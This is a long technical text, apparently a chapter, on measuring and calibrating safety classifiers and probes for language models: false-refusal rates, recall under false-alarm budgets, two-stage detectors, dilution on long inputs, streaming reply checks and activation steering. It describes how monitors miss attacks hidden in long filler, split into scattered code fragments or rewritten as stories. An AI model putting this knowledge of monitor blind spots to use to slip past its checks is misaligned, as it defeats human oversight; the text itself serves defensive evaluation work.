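### Reading a published refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow deployment for a month, meaning it processed live traffic without acting on its decisions. They report that it flagged 0.05% of queries, and they compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the drop is hard to interpret because the two rates measure different things.

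The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over a model with no detectors, or 19 extra conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude's app. The increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 system. The 0.05% is a share of queries. A conversation can contain several queries, so the same detector will usually have a higher rate per conversation than per query. If a refusal anywhere in a conversation counted in the 2025 sample, a detector that wrongly refused 0.05% of queries would refuse something in about 0.4% of eight-query conversations, assuming independent errors, which is close to the 2025 figure.

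The systems also had different targets. The 2025 thresholds allowed the refusal rate to rise by up to 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues aimed for 0.1% of WildChat in the systems described above. When they rebuilt the older design and set it to 0.1%, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the apparent improvement came before the new architecture. The final system refused slightly more than the version that refused 0.038%, and its clearer advantages were in cost and resistance to attack.

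Both figures count refusals in ordinary traffic, which Anthropic had not sorted into harmful and harmless, so they may include correct refusals as well as false alarms. For the final system, false alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of queries, which limits how many innocent people the detector can affect.

A detector's flag rate gives the developer almost no information about how many harmful exchanges it misses. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and the detector flags 500. It may have caught 90 harmful exchanges and raised 410 false alarms, or caught 10 and raised 490. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so the developer has to measure recall in a separate test on harmful cases.

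Even that test can count cases the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts and then ran them on 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 340 of the indirect requests but only 12 of the blunt ones. The monitors were also weakest on the indirect requests. Among these, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. The detector Llama Guard 3, for example, caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones.

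A detector adds little when the model would have refused anyway, so recall on all harmful requests makes it look more useful than it is. Lowering the threshold helped, but even when set to flag 10% of harmless prompts, the four detectors that read text still missed more than a third of the requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when softened. Karne made these requests by rewriting benchmark prompts, so the figures may not carry over to real users. Developers can easily repeat the test by first running the model without the detector, then measuring the detector's recall on the harmful requests the model answered.

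### Why a good ranking can still make a poor alarm

Developers often compare detectors by AUROC, which measures how well they rank harmful cases above harmless ones. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but a product has to use one. A detector could score every harmful message above 95% of harmless messages but below the other 5%. Its AUROC would be high, at 0.95. But if the developer can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of harmless messages, the threshold has to be higher than every harmful message's score, so the detector catches nothing.

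Gao defines an "alarm policy" as a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold. He tested in four settings whether monitors with good AUROCs make good alarm policies. In each setting, he used one group of harmless cases to set thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep false alarms within a limit of 5% or 10%, then measured the results on other cases. The monitors used a model's activations, and in the first two settings they also used features of the visible text.

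| Test data | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall at 5% budget | Recall at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a message concerns a high-stakes situation | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| LASR | Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent's task will fail | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

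The last row has no results because Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, which is too few. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate is 5%, the chance that none of *m* harmless cases exceeds the threshold is 0.95 to the power *m*, which first falls below 5% when *m* is 59. With fewer cases, even a threshold set at the highest harmless score has more than a 5% chance of being too low to keep false alarms within 5%. By the same formula, a 10% budget needs 29 cases and a 0.05% budget needs about 6,000. The cases must be independent, so 6,000 exchanges from 30 long sessions would not be enough.

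Even when a threshold exists, having too few calibration cases can lower recall. In the Models Under Pressure setting, Gao had 69 harmless messages, enough for a 5% budget only if the threshold was the highest score among them. On the test, 0.7% of harmless messages exceeded that threshold. Part of the missing recall is therefore due to the caution a small sample requires, and a larger sample might recover some of it. LASR had 372 harmless cases, and Gao attributes its poor result at 5% mainly to overlap between the scores of the two groups.

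On AgentDojo, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% false-alarm budget. The AUROC is for single attempts, but each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the budget. The threshold therefore had to be above the highest of several harmless scores. With ten attempts per case, a text-only monitor caught 5% of positive cases at this budget. It caught 36% when Gao reanalysed the data with one attempt per case, although that sample had only 14 positive cases. A product that never retries tasks would need its own calibration and could get quite different results.

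Calibration was also a problem on AgentDojo. For two of the other monitors, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result at least as bad as the 18.7% would have had a probability of about 0.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gao's four settings can't show how often such monitors fail in products. Both agent tests used one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo had two fewer positive cases than he had planned for. In the first two settings, adding activations to the text features raised recall at the 5% budget, from 38% to 64% in one and from 61% to 72% in the other.

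He also trained a monitor specifically for low false alarm rates. On LASR, this reduced AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised recall at the 10% budget from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A version for the 5% budget did worse than the original, and he had already seen the test results, so this doesn't establish that the training method works reliably. It does show that a monitor with a higher AUROC can work worse as an alarm.

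### Checking in two stages

A single threshold has to keep both misses and false alarms low, but a developer can split this task between two detectors. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a second detector, which uses more compute and decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block anyone, so the developer can set the first threshold low.

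In one two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first detector's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal attack tests. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second detector, which they had set to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. Together the two refused 0.036% of production traffic. In the final system, the first stage is a probe on the model's activations, and it escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The system refused 0.05% of traffic overall, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

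A first stage like this would escalate 55,000 of the million exchanges in the example. Suppose these include 98 of the 100 harmful ones. Harmful cases are then about 18 times as common among the escalated exchanges as in all traffic. If the second detector catches 92% of them and wrongly flags 0.9% of the harmless ones, it again produces about 90 correct alarms and 500 false ones. The second detector can therefore have a false alarm rate 18 times as high as the single detector's and produce the same result.

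That target is harder to meet than it seems, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are the ones most like harmful ones. A detector that flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic may flag a much larger share of these. The developer should therefore set the second threshold using exchanges that the first stage has escalated, and check the whole system's false alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

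The second detector can't recover anything the first one misses. If an alarm needs both detectors to flag an exchange, and each has 95% recall alone, together they catch between 90% and 95%, depending on how much their misses overlap. Cunningham and colleagues relax this requirement in the final system by averaging the two scores for escalated exchanges, with slightly more weight on the probe. The average worked better than either detector alone on their attack data. They suggest this is because the probe picks up different signals. Its scores agreed less with a separate detector's scores than two separate detectors' scores agreed with each other.

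A developer might instead run two detectors on everything and act if either one flags an exchange, which can catch more but also raises more false alarms. In Karne's tests, the best such pair reduced the number of softened requests that got past the monitors and received an answer from 153 to 108. It also raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.8%, and the best single detector let through only 116 when set to that same rate. When the combined false alarm rate was held to 1%, no pair used this way beat the best single detector. In most pairs, the two detectors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

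Adjusting the threshold may not help if the second stage uses a model that reasons before giving a verdict, although such a model may seem suitable because it only has to read a small share of the traffic. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a reasoning detector that gave 99.8% of cases a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. If too many harmless cases score 1, raising the threshold can't separate them from the harmful ones. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the detector kept only about a tenth of its recall.

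The second stage can also leave uncertain cases undecided. *SIRF* (2026) describes a production system for content risk in which a second model reviews the alarms of a simpler one. When its confidence is high, the second model escalates the cases it classifies as bad and releases those it classifies as harmless. The rest go through the existing process. It escalated about 10% of the alarms automatically, and the harmless cases it released amounted to about 20% of the first model's false alarms. The release threshold is looser than the escalation threshold and corresponds to 85–90% precision, so perhaps one in eight of the released cases should have stayed under review.

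## Testing on long inputs and unfinished replies

A threshold that works on short messages can fail on long ones. The owner of the web shop might paste in 100,000 tokens of server log, and a probe scores each one separately. The developer has to choose a rule for combining these scores into one number, and that number usually depends on the length of the text.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

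Suppose a probe gives the tokens of a text the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Positive scores point to harm, and the detector acts if the combined score *S* is above zero. The simplest rule takes the mean:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose a harmful request takes up 300 tokens that score +4 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 1,000-token text, the mean is +0.5, so the detector acts. In a 100,000-token text, the mean is −0.985 and the request gets through. A lower threshold for long texts probably wouldn't help, because a text without the request would score −1, only 0.015 lower, and real documents differ from one another by more than that.

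The maximum rule uses only the highest score:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Adding harmless text can't lower the maximum token score, so the request scores +4 at any length. But every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one in 100,000 harmless tokens scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the rule flags about 1% of harmless 1,000-token inputs. It flags nearly all harmless 900,000-token inputs, which contain nine such tokens on average.

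Attention weighting is a compromise, in which the probe learns how much each token should count:

S = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ), with aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is a processed version of the token's activations and q is a list of numbers learned in training. If the 300 harmful tokens each get 55 times the weight of a harmless one, the score is about +3.8 at 1,000 tokens but −0.3 at 100,000. The weighting delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it, because the small weights of the 99,700 harmless tokens add up.

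A rolling window averages the scores of a fixed number of neighbouring tokens, say ten, and takes the highest average. A window with one token at +5 and nine at −1 averages −0.4, below the threshold, while ten harmful tokens in a row average +4. The false alarm rate still rises with length because longer texts contain more windows, but a false alarm now usually requires several high scores close together.

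An exponential moving average does something similar with less memory. It updates a running score after each token,

eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁,

and the detector uses the highest value reached. The constant α sets how fast the running score forgets. With α = 0.5, the newest token counts for half, so the same spike of +5 lifts the running score from −1 to +2 and triggers the detector.

Combining many tokens also protects a probe against small disturbances in the text. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that combining tokens limited the loss from a typo in one place to half a percentage point. When typos were spread through the text, probes that used attention or a maximum still lost about 3.8 points.

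### The Gemini probes on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues compared how well these rules detected requests for hacking help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured nine error rates and kept some kinds of text out of training.

| Kind of text | Used in training | Used to choose the threshold | Weight of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless traffic | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | 2 |
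| Multi-turn harmless conversations about security | Yes | No | 2 |
| Long harmless traffic | No | No | 50 |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | 5 |
| Long attacks | No | No | 5 |
| Short attacks with known jailbreaks applied | No | No | 5 |
| Short attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | 5 |

The weights reflect how rare attacks are. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, while a false alarm on a security question that resembles an attack gets little weight. The researchers trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, and kept the best of the 100. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Even the short test involved a distribution shift, because its harmless prompts were all about coding and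 none of the harmless validation prompts were.

The long traffic was synthetic. The researchers took real coding queries, had Gemini recall related GitHub repositories, and packed these around each query until the prompt was close to the model's limit. The prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

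The table below gives the main results. The prompted models in the last three rows are ordinary language models instructed to classify the input. AlphaEvolve, which designed one of the probes, is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best.

| Detector | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged | Multi-turn harmless flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Weighted error |
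|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long data | 0.6% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Maximum | 0.3% | 7.76% | 3.28% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
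| Maximum, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.84% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 38.52% | 38.14% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Rolling window in training, maximum in use | 0.5% | 1.85% | 11.48% | 8.12% | 1.73% | 22.01% | 22.97% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.72% | 6.56% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 27.61% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 14.75% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
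| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.11% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 33.87% | 2.21% |

The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. They also flagged almost none of the long harmless prompts, so a developer who tested long inputs only for false alarms would have thought the probes worked very well. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting causes too many alarms on long inputs, but their table shows the opposite.

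The 20-head maximum probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts. Each head is a separate set of learned weights, and the probe adds up the maximum value from each head. These maximums can't fall as the text gets longer, so the total tends to rise towards a threshold chosen on short text. The version with fewer heads flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts.

Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further experiments. It uses attention to weight the tokens within each ten-token window. It missed 3.03% of long attacks. The published percentages imply that there were 231 such attacks, which would mean seven misses. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The probe's false alarm rate on long harmless prompts was 1.23%. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms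 on long inputs would be correct, so it would need a second stage. The lowest error in the study came from combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received about 8% of inputs from the probe, although the margins of error were wide.

On multi-turn conversations, the selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks and flagged 11.48% of the harmless conversations. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may be one reason. On the same conversations, the moving-average probe missed 5.41% of the attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless ones, so it had mostly learned to flag talk about security.

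Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than every probe in the table, despite the claim in the text that one probe outperforms all the language models. The published totals also fit a weight of 2 for a missed attack better than the stated 5. If the errors are recalculated with 5, Flash still has the lowest at 3.1%, but that probe, at about 3.6%, beats Pro at 4.2%. The stronger argument for the probes is that they reach similar error rates at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

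### Long training data or a different rule

Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, with false alarms on 1.17% of long harmless prompts. But the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive.

Changing the rule and training on short data worked nearly as well as training an attention probe on long data. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and AlphaEvolve's design 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long data. AlphaEvolve's design had some advantage because the search that produced it used a few long inputs to score candidates. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their results, the selected probe clearly beat the ordinary attention probe, but it beat AlphaEvolve's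 design no more than about half the time.

The better remedy depends on how many probes the developer needs to train. Probes are small, so a company that trains one and keeps it for a year might easily accept 22 times the cost. That cost was a serious obstacle for Kramár and colleagues, who were comparing many designs from 100 starting points each and tried about 2,500 in the AlphaEvolve search alone. With either remedy, the developer needs long texts for the test, because tests on short ones did not reveal that the mean and attention probes would fail.

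Both remedies still missed many multi-turn and disguised attacks. The attention probe trained on long data missed 29.34% of multi-turn attacks and 35.50% of attacks rewritten as stories, and the selected probe missed 26.25% and 42.46%, respectively. The stories hid the harmful request in a narrative, and their length wasn't the difficulty.

The long test was also narrower than real use. It compared short prompts with prompts near the model's limit, so it provides little evidence about inputs such as a 30,000-token contract or an afternoon of debugging. Every long attack in the test also contained an intact harmful request. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks in which someone splits a question into fragments, hides them in functions scattered through a codebase, and asks the model to put them together. Every ten-token stretch of such an input may look harmless. A probe might still detect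 the attack, since the activations at each token also depend on the text before it, but the Gemini test can't show whether it would.

### Length and detectors that read text

A detector that uses a separate language model doesn't explicitly average token scores, but it can still miss a short harmful passage in a long text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful and harmless samples inside neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 detectors, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately, recall on harmful samples fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The share of harmless samples that the detectors passed fell by only 1.3 points.

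To test whether length itself was responsible, the researchers also filled the space with copies of the harmful sample. Recall then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% with neutral padding. Dilution was therefore the larger cause, though length alone also lowered recall. In six of the detectors, the share of attention on the harmful passage dropped to between a third and a fifth of its original value. When the researchers hid the padding from these detectors, average recall rose from 48% to 70%.

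Some detectors stopped giving usable answers. At the greatest length tested, nearly 40% of the outputs from one, WildGuard, didn't follow the required format, and the researchers counted these as errors. A product's developer has to decide whether an unreadable output blocks the text or lets it through. A test that drops unreadable outputs doesn't measure the effects of that choice.

A common remedy is to split the text into pieces. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), most guard models read 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at a time, and cutting off the rest lets an attacker hide a harmful request behind harmless filler. HaloGuard reads overlapping windows and flags the input if any window looks unsafe. Each window contains less filler, so the harmful request is less diluted. In *LongGuard*, splitting the input with settings chosen by length improved the average result of six detectors by 22%.

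Flagging an input if any of its windows is unsafe applies the maximum rule to windows instead of tokens. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, an input of 10,000 tokens needs about four checks and one of 900,000 needs about 440. If each check had a false alarm rate of 0.05% and the errors were independent, the detector would wrongly flag about 0.2% of the shorter inputs and 20% of the longer ones. As with sessions, the developer should measure the rate directly on whole inputs of each length.

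Changing the threshold doesn't always help. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied a detector that compares an input's last-token activations with those of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden short examples. On harmful content, its average AUROC over two models fell from 0.742 for inputs of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 for inputs over 1,000. That is close to guessing, so no threshold would have worked well. Comparing long inputs with longer examples raised the AUROC to 0.722, and also reading the activations at every 256th token raised it to 0.828.

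The position of the harmful text matters as much as its length. A second part of Ronchetti's detector reads only the first 256 tokens, yet it did better on the long harmful prompts than the part that read everything. Those prompts were harmful from beginning to end, so the opening was enough. In another of his tests, the detector had to check an answer against a document that came before it. The 256-token limit cut the answer from every long input, so the second part could not judge it.

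A developer can turn these experiments into a test that takes fairly little effort. The developer places short labelled messages, both harmful and harmless, at the start, middle and end of padding typical of the product's inputs, and repeats this at several lengths up to the product's limit. Some of the harmless messages should look suspicious. The results should list misses and false alarms separately for each length and position. The test should also include some naturally long inputs, because padded ones have an abrupt change of subject that a detector might respond to.

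### Scoring a reply before it is finished

Cunningham and colleagues found that the scattered-fragment attacks often became easier to detect once the model started to answer, because the reply put the pieces together. But a detector that checks replies often has to decide before most of the reply has been written.

A detector that passes a finished reply in a test may cut off the same reply in live use, where it checks the text before the reply is complete. Suppose a manager asks for a phishing email to use in staff training, and the reply starts with the email and then lists the signs that give it away. The whole reply is clearly training material, but the first 100 tokens are just a phishing email. If a reply instead begins with harmless history and ends with dangerous instructions, a test on the finished text may count it as caught, even though in live use the alarm would come after the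 user had read most of the instructions.

The labels also cause problems in training, because they usually apply to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 200 harmless tokens, and only one becomes harmful. If the developer trains the probe to predict the final label at every token, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The probe's best prediction for that opening is a 50% chance of harm, even though the text is harmless.

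Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. The first was to smooth the scores. A logit is a raw score before conversion into a probability, with zero meaning 50%. If zₜ is the logit at token *t*, the smoothed score is the mean of the last 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

When the score covers a window of tokens, a single odd token has little effect, while a harmful passage raises the score for as long as it lasts. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones gave worse results.

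They also changed how much each position counts in training. The loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, became a weighted sum over positions:

loss = Σ wₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

Here *y* is the label of the whole exchange and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. The constant τ controls how much more weight high scores get, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has 900 positions with a score of −4, followed by 100 with a score of +4. Each of the later positions gets about 3,000 times the weight of an earlier one, so the harmless opening accounts for 0.3% of the weight, compared with 90% if all positions were weighted equally. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

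The same weights also penalize false alarms heavily. If one position in a harmless exchange scores +4 and the other 999 score −4, the first gets about 75% of the weight. This suits a live detector, because one alarm is enough to end the reply.

Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. The combination also beat training on the highest score so far, which resembles live use more closely but lets the probe learn from only one position at a time. The test data were about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the system, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how the method works on very long inputs.

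For live use, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores. They hadn't tried the moving average in training because the mean worked well and was easy to implement.

The 16-token mean used in training and the moving average can give different results on the same text. Setting α to 2/17 is a common way to match a moving average to a 16-token mean, although the paper doesn't give the value it used. Suppose a reply scores −1 at every token except for one spike of +10. With this α, the moving average rises to about +0.3, while the 16-token mean rises only to about −0.3, because the moving average gives the newest token nearly twice the weight. With a threshold of zero, only the moving average raises an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues also used the moving average in their evaluation, so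 their results apply to the rule they meant to deploy. A developer who set the threshold using the 16-token mean and then deployed the moving average could get an unexpected false alarm rate.

Attention weighting can also run during a reply. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can update its weighted average after each token by storing two numbers per head. But they tested their probes only on inputs and didn't study when to stop a reply, so their error rates don't measure how well the probes would work during one.

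Detectors need to flag harmful replies early as well as reliably. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a detector trained on unfinished replies, using 29,000 prompts and replies with approximate labels for individual tokens. It scored above 95%, comparable to detectors that read the whole reply, after seeing on average the first 18% of the tokens, which would be 90 tokens of a 500-token reply. That average could include some replies that the detector stopped only near the end, when a user is most likely to have already read something dangerous.

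A simple count of caught replies doesn't show how late the detector flagged each one. Cunningham and colleagues judged the harmfulness of the complete reply and counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged the reply at any point, which they acknowledge may underestimate how many attacks succeed. A stricter test would judge only the text that reached the user before the alarm, and count the attack as successful if that text already contained the dangerous steps.

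Detectors built for unfinished replies can also miss harmful passages in long texts. *LongGuard* tested one such detector, Qwen3Guard-Stream, in its strict setting. It caught 85% of the harmful samples at 256 words and 18% at 32,768 words. For the related detector built for finished text, the rate fell from 88% to 33%.

A developer can test for both delay and length by replaying saved replies through the detector as if the model were still writing them. The replay should use the same smoothing rule and batch size as the live system and include the preceding conversation. If the app shows text immediately and the detector checks every 50 tokens, up to 50 harmful tokens can appear before the detector checks them. Holding back each batch until it has been checked prevents this but slows the reply. As with sessions, the developer should set the threshold using the highest score in each harmless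 reply rather than the final one.

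## Testing whether a steering correction holds up

Suppose a homework app's model praises weak essays, so the developer steers it to be franker. The developer then has to find out whether the replies became franker, whether some became too harsh, and what else changed.

### Finding a direction and setting its strength

To steer through activations, the developer first needs a direction *v* for frankness. The usual method starts from pairs of examples that differ in the target behaviour, in this case the same essay with a frank reply and with a flattering one. The developer runs both examples through the model, records the activations at one stage of the computation, and subtracts the flattering reply's activations from the frank one's. The average difference over all pairs is *v*.

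Suppose activations were two numbers, one for frankness and one for curtness. In one pair, the frank reply has the activations (3, 1) and the flattering one (1, 1), a difference of (2, 0). In another, they are (2, 3) and (0, 1), a difference of (2, 2), because that frank reply was also curt. The average difference is *v* = (2, 1). When the developer replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* to increase frankness, curtness rises half as much. Real activations contain thousands of unlabeled numbers, so the developer can't spot this problem by looking at *v*.

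The developer then tries several values of the strength α and keeps the one with the best results. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, sets α once on calibration examples and keeps it fixed while the test conditions change. This resembles live use, where nobody retunes the strength for each user.

A fixed steering strength can be too weak for one pupil and too strong for another. Suppose the activations score −3 along the frankness direction when a pupil begs for praise, 0 when they ask for comments, and 3 when they ask for harsh criticism. Replies are frank enough at a score of 2 or higher, but above 6 the model invents mistakes in correct work. The table shows the score after three kinds of steering.

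| Pupil's message | Score without steering | Constant push of 4 | Push of 4 only if the score is below 2 | Floor at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begs for praise | −3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Asks for comments | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Asks for harsh criticism | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

No single push strength works for all three pupils, because the first needs at least 5 and the last can take at most 3. Conditional steering, which applies the push only when a condition is met, leaves the last pupil's reply unchanged but is still too weak for the first.

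The last column shows activation capping, which acts only when a score leaves its permitted range and moves it just to the limit. With *v* scaled to length 1, the update is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the score along *v* and τ is the limit. Despite the name "capping", the limit in this formula is a floor. Suppose τ = 2. At a score of −3, the minimum is −5, so the update adds 5*v* and the score rises to 2. At a score of 3, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

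The example favours capping because it assumes that a score of 2 means the same thing for every input. It also assumes that a push along *v* always makes the reply franker.

### Inputs that respond in the wrong direction

Steering has the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets.

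An average can easily hide this. If steering moves two thirds of inputs by +3 and the rest by −2, the mean is about +1.3, which looks like a modest success. The developer might respond by raising α, but that may make the remaining third worse.

Before steering anything, a developer can get some warning that it will be unreliable by checking the pairs used to find *v*. Braun and colleagues compared each pair's difference with the average difference by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. When the similarities were high, steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way. Comparing *v* with another direction that already works is less useful, because directions found from the same questions with different prompts had similarities as low as 0.07 and still performed about equally well.

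The experiment used a small, old model and scored a single answer token, so the one-third figure may not apply to essay feedback from a newer model. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) had already found that reasonable changes to a prompt could stop steering from working well for several concepts. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), suggests that adding one fixed vector is too simple when a single straight direction doesn't represent the behaviour well. For example, frankness about spelling and frankness about a weak argument may not be the same direction.

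### Too much change, too little, or the wrong kind

Steering can also change the output in the right direction and still give the user a bad result. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) divides the error into miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) and side effects (changes nobody requested). Its experiments used prompts rather than activations to steer, but the same division works for both.

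In the evaluation, language models rewrote texts on request, and each text was scored from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The four scores place each text at a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request specifies a move from one point to another. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The side-effect score is the size of the unrequested change, divided by the size of the whole change the model made.

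Suppose a user asks a model to make a text 0.4 harder to read and change nothing else. The model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.4 more formal. Miscalibration is the shortfall divided by the requested change, 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The total change has length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side-effect score is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The total steering error is the distance between the request and the result, √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41.

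On 2,048 requests, Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the four levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects improved much less. The best median score in the Llama family was 0.718, which means the unrequested part of a change was slightly larger than the part along the requested direction.

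The models tended to make a text more formal when they made it harder to read. Requests that went against this tendency, such as "harder to read but less formal", had a median error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests consistent with it. More detailed prompts reduced the 8B model's miscalibration to as little as 0.444 but left severe side effects.

To reduce the 8B model's errors, Chang and colleagues then trained it on a simpler version of the task with only difficulty and formality. The table gives mean scores, which aren't comparable with the medians above.

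| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| After training to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| After training to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

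Training on either measure alone made the other one worse. The untrained model's side-effect score was low partly because the model returned the original text unchanged for 13.2% of requests, which produces no side effects. A steering layer too weak to do anything will likewise pass every test of side effects, so the developer has to report both measures together.

### Side effects of activation steering

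Activation steering can have side effects well beyond style. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including activation steering, further training and prompts, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It measured how clearly replies expressed a target concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, and how far steering lowered the model's scores for fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities.

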